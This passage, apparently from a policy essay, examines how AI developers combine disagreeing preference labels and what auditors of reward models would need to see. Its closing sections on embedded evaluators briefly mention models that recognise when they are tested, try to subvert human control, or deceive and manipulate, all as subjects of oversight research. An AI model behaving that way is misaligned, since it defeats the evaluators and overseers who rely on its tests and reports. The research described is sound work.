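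| Maximal lottery | A | One-third each | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% |
| Proportional rule | A 60%, B 40% | One-third each | B 38%, C 34%, A 28% |

Kim and colleagues proved that no rule can both always give a Condorcet winner 100% probability and guarantee every group some fraction of its share. If 51% prefer one answer and 49% another, the first requirement leaves nothing for the 49%. They therefore add a setting that shifts the rule gradually from proportional results towards always picking the Condorcet winner. An auditor would need to know that setting, and the people affected could reasonably argue about it.

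Another approach keeps the disagreement instead of resolving it. Halpern and colleagues describe pairwise calibrated rewards, from a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers. The developer trains a small set of reward models, each with a weight. For every pair of answers, the weights of the models that prefer the first should add up to the share of people who prefer it:

sum of w_k over the models k with r_k(a) > r_k(b) = P(a preferred to b)

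In the five-person example, two weighted models together match every share exactly. One has weight 0.6 and ranks A over B over C, and the other has weight 0.4 and ranks B over C over A. A single Bradley-Terry model could not do this. The method does not need to sort annotators into groups first.

An auditor can check the calibration against pooled comparisons, but this won't always show whether the reward models represent real people, because groups with different rankings can produce the same share on every pair. The set also doesn't specify how the system should handle disagreement. The system could show several answers, merge them, choose the reward model that best fits the user, or pick one at random according to the weights. In the five-person example, random selection gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, but merging the answers could produce something that neither group ranked.

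### When the ballots are predictions

People can't vote on every answer a chatbot gives, so many of these designs apply a stated rule to predicted preferences. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, describes an early example developed at DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*, the system wrote 16 candidate statements on questions such as whether to tax unhealthy foods. A reward model predicted each person's preferences, and the system selected the statement with the highest average predicted welfare. The Habermas Machine similarly uses a fixed voting rule between two learned steps.

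Counting votes exactly does not correct errors in the votes themselves. Suppose a system predicts how each of the five people would vote between A and B, and each prediction has an independent 75% chance of being right. This is close to the 74.5% accuracy that Wojtowicz and colleagues achieved in predicting individuals' choices between chatbot answers. Most of the predicted votes would then be for B 38% of the time, even though most of the five people prefer A.

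A larger population helps only if the errors are balanced. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. If the model misreads a quarter of the supporters on each side, about 55% of the predicted votes still go to A, so a large sample would nearly always choose A. But if it misreads a quarter of A's supporters and none of B's, A's predicted share falls to 45%, and B wins however large the sample is. An auditor who reran the count would also get B, so the rerun would not reveal the error.

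*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* suggests going further and letting people give feedback in any form, including free text, which a language model would convert into ratings. This would partly address the complaint that ballots leave out too much. It would also add another learned step before the count, and an error in that step would look like a genuine preference when the rule was applied.

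### When training misses the rule

Training can also fail to reproduce a rule even when the ballots are accurate. The experiments by Kim and colleagues can test for this directly, because their proportional rule has a guarantee that holds for any set of preferences.

The first test of the rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, with 100,000 sampled comparisons and no language model. The published averages imply that the rule guarantees every film at least about 26% of its proportional share. The worst-served film under the rule got 49% of its share. Under both RLHF and Nash learning, the worst-served film got nothing.

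They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on simulated preferences among ten colours. For any two colours, the rule's limits add up to at most 100%, so all ten add up to at most 500%. The rule therefore guarantees each colour at least a fifth of its proportional share. In the trained model, the worst-served colour got about 9% of its proportional share. This was better than under DPO, where the figure was effectively zero, but less than half the guaranteed minimum.

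Limited data may explain part of the shortfall. The 10,000 comparisons covered ten questions, or about 22 for each pair of colours if spread evenly. The experiment does not separate the effect of limited data from that of training errors. An auditor who relied on the proof would have overestimated how well the model treated small groups.

The gap was difficult to measure on more realistic prompts. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the model's answers by the group they suited, and they warn that its errors add noise to the results. For preferences about expertise, the worst-served group got 14% of its share under the proportional rule and 13% under DPO. For preferences about style, the figures were 50% and 38%.

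An and Du compare two kinds of learned auction. In one, the network is penalized during training when bidders could gain by lying. In the other, the network's structure rules out such gains under the model's assumptions. The penalty allows a wider range of auctions but provides only statistical evidence that bidders can't gain by lying, while the structure provides a proof but limits what the network can learn. Developers of language models face a similar choice. If they put a voting rule in the loss, it can influence every answer the model gives, but an auditor has to test whether the model learned it. If ordinary code instead applies the rule to a shortlist of finished answers, the auditor can verify each choice from the recorded ballots, but the rule doesn't affect which answers reach the shortlist.

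## What would an auditor need to see, and against what standard?

An auditor has to know what the labels are for, as well as the written rule for counting them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers. Under extension, labellers stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case. They should choose what the designers would have chosen, and the designers can overrule them freely. Under evidence, labellers tell the designers something new, either a fact or what a community believes or prefers. Under authority, labellers decide on behalf of a wider public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act on it even if they disagree.

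A single labeller has no such authority. Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

### One label under each standard

In the college example, suppose 80 of 100 labellers prefer the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, and the developer takes a majority vote and records a single label in favour of that answer. Whether the label is a good one depends on the role:

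| Role | What the auditor compares the label with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own choice | Passes if the designers wanted short, general advice |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether the answer covers the main ways to pay for college | Fails, because the answer omits one of them |
| Evidence about preferences | How users' preferences divide | Fails, because the label hides the 20% who disagreed |
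| Authority | The decision of a representative group | Fails, because most of the labellers were high-income customers |

Under extension, the 20 dissenting labels are noise, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to remove them. A majority vote can also work well for facts. If 101 labellers each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But the 80 labellers here probably did not make independent mistakes, since few of them would ever need the grant. Coyne points out that sometimes only people in a particular situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. For such evidence, a wide range of experience matters more than exact proportions.

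If the label is meant as evidence about preferences, the developer could partly repair it by recording the 80% share instead of the winner. If the label is meant to carry authority, the developer would have to recruit different people. A representative panel might still vote to leave the grant out, and majority rule is the usual way to settle such disagreements. But Coyne notes that a minority has more reason to accept majority rule if it can expect to win on other questions. Low-income students who lost every vote about money would have less reason to accept it, so the developer might need to give their group more weight.

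Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality that labellers judge. The company can decide a chatbot's tone, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Medication doses call for evidence about facts, offensiveness calls for evidence about community standards, and political controversies call for authority. The developer still has to combine these judgements when, say, the more helpful answer is also the more offensive one. Coyne leaves open how to do this, but notes that the same three roles are available for that decision.

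### When the stated role is not the real one

Some developers have described the role fairly openly. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", which is extension. The same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not remove people for disagreeing. Coyne classes this as evidence, though Anthropic also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which would have let in some of the researchers' own views.

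Instructions can leave labellers unsure whose standards to apply. OpenAI asked its labellers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One labeller might have applied company policy, another a personal standard, and a third the standards of the community. An auditor who found disagreement in the resulting data could not tell whether the labellers had used different standards or had applied the same one and reached different judgments.

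A more serious problem arises when a company says that the public decided but recruits only labellers who agree with its staff. Coyne compares this to laundering responsibility, because the labellers appear to take on the blame for a harmful answer while the company keeps control. To detect it, an auditor would need the developer to state the labellers' role in advance and then disclose how it selected them. The rate at which labellers agree with one another is a common measure of quality and suits extension and evidence about facts, but it would not help here because a representative group should disagree about as much as the public does.

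### What each level of access allows

When a model combines preferences given in a prompt, access to outputs is enough for all three kinds of audit. Reward models trained on pooled comparisons are harder. In the table, each level includes the ones above it:

| Access | Outcome check | Prediction test | Explanation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Partial, using surveys of the people affected | Only by extrapolating from earlier answers | No |
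| Reward model | Yes, for answers that the auditor has people compare | Yes, using the same new comparisons | Only for the features of an answer that affect its score |
| Comparisons with labeller identifiers | Yes, including gains and losses for each labeller | Yes, using the original preferences | Partial, by checking the stated rule against the data |
| Sampling and training code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the auditor can afford to retrain |

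An auditor who sees only the language model's outputs can measure whose views it expresses but cannot tell why it expresses them. Access to the reward model removes one complication, because its scores do not depend on how strongly the final training step pulled the language model towards its starting point. But the scores do not show whose preferences went into them. Suppose B scores 0.62, A 0.31 and C −0.93. The five people in the running example produce these scores, and 60% of them prefer A to B. A different population, in which 58% prefer B to A, 78% prefer A to C and 82% prefer B to C, would produce the same scores. Ranking B above A goes against the majority in the first group but agrees with it in the second, and the auditor cannot tell which group the scores came from.

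The comparisons would answer that question, and identifiers would also show which labels came from the same person. Suppose A won 600 of 1,000 labels against B. With identifiers, the auditor might discover that four people supplied 150 labels each for A, while 16 people supplied 25 each for B, so B lost even though four in five labellers preferred it. Identifiers also let the auditor estimate each person's gain or loss.

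Even this dataset has gaps. It has no labels from applicants the developer turned away, so labellers may appear to agree because of how the developer screened them. If the developer stored only the majority's verdict on each pair, the disagreement is lost. The dataset alone also doesn't show which answers the sampling step excluded before labelling.

The code supplies most of the missing information. In the five-person example, the sampling code determines how often C appears, and so whether A or B wins the weighted Borda count. The training code shows whether a majority vote came first. With both, the auditor can change one step, retrain the reward model and see whether the ranking changes. This takes far less compute than retraining the whole language model, although it leaves the final training step untested. The auditor would also want logs showing that the developer ran this code on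 this data. Even with full access, the auditor cannot recover information that was never collected, such as how strongly people felt when they could only pick a winner.

### The cost to labellers' privacy

Labellers judge answers about religion, sex and politics, so a file of one person's choices can amount to a record of their beliefs. Removing names gives limited protection. In a pool of 1,500 people, two genders, five age bands, four levels of education and ten regions make 400 combinations, an average of fewer than four people in each. Some combinations will contain only one person, and anyone who knows those four facts about that person could find the rest of the record. Labellers who expect the company to examine their individual choices also have a reason to give the answers they think it wants, and those answers would reflect their guess at the company's views instead of their own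 judgement.

Auditors can limit the harm to labellers' privacy by asking for less data. A random code for each labeller, without demographic details, is enough to count each person's labels and check whether people contradicted themselves. Comparisons between groups do need demographic details, but the auditor could run the analysis on the developer's premises and take away only totals for groups above a minimum size. The smallest minorities would then be missing from the results, and they may be the people an outcome check most needs to cover. Asking labellers for consent before they start is fairer to them, but if some groups refuse more often than others, the audit will be less accurate for those groups.

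### What developers disclose

Published information falls well short of the third level. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) compiled in December 2025, scores Anthropic's disclosures about Claude 4. Anthropic said that it used labelling services and paid contractors, and that platform workers' tasks included "preference selection". It did not name its vendors or disclose the instructions it gave them, and it described further details about its sources of human data as proprietary. Anthropic's earlier research papers contain instructions, but CRFM gave no credit for them because it was unclear whether they still applied. Anthropic had published wellbeing standards for labellers but not what they were paid.

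The report's questions about human-generated data cover sources, instructions and working conditions. A developer could answer all of them fully without revealing what it does when labellers disagree. The closest question requires a developer to list every method it uses to process the data. Anthropic mentioned deduplication and classification, but Stanford CRFM gave no credit because the list might be incomplete. So a reader can't tell whether Anthropic took a majority vote before training. These answers concern a model that Anthropic has since replaced, and they are less informative about labelling than the papers both companies published in 2022.

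Some developers also publish specifications of how their models should behave. These are a useful standard for labels in the extension role, because they make the designers' judgement public. If a specification requires the model to present both sides of a political dispute, an auditor can check whether its answers do so. But labellers may disagree about what a fair presentation looks like, and such a requirement provides no way to combine their views. A rule that ranks a company's instructions above a user's also does not help to decide between two users of equal standing. To serve as an aggregation rule, a specification would have to state whose preferences count, how much weight each person gets and how to resolve conflicts.

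### What outside evaluators can examine

Until recently, outsiders mostly worked at the first level, with some additions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving evaluators early versions of models, selected test results and, in some cases, the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reviewed and approved what the evaluators published.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing only the finished model is inadequate. Apollo's main concerns are that dangerous behaviour may occur inside a company before release, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them. The argument also suits preference data, since developers decide whom to ask and how to combine their answers long before the model is finished. But proposals for deeper access have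 had other priorities. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside companies, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) writes that the six-member team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures.

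Anthropic describes the evaluators' task as reporting on the risks of building its models. METR's access may well include labelling data, but this task gives METR no particular reason to study how Anthropic weighs labellers who disagree.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gives their subject as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive source code and "training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs. Preference comparisons are training data, so this wording could cover them. The assessments themselves ask about other things:

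- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control, and whether training encourages it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed to test the monitoring systems again.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
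- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Apollo comes closest to seeing preference data, because it will have access to relevant training data and records of changes to training. But a reward model could fail to reflect the preferences of a fifth of its labellers without making any model more likely to resist control, and Apollo would have no reason to report that in its assessment.

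NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the researchers it interviewed said the programme falls far short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. However, Transluce has secured the right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An assessor on these terms could request the comparisons with pseudonymous identifiers, and the public would at least learn whether the request was refused.

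An evaluator may be given evidence that others cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, much of which was open to several interpretations. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to supply the missing material because it could help other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

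How the same terms affect a preference audit would depend on the labellers' role. If labellers only extend the designers' judgement, a confidential check may be good enough, because the designers set the standard and can see the evidence. If the company says labellers represent the public, the public has a stronger claim to know how the company chose them and counted their votes. Publishing group totals and the counting rule would meet much of that claim without releasing individual labels.
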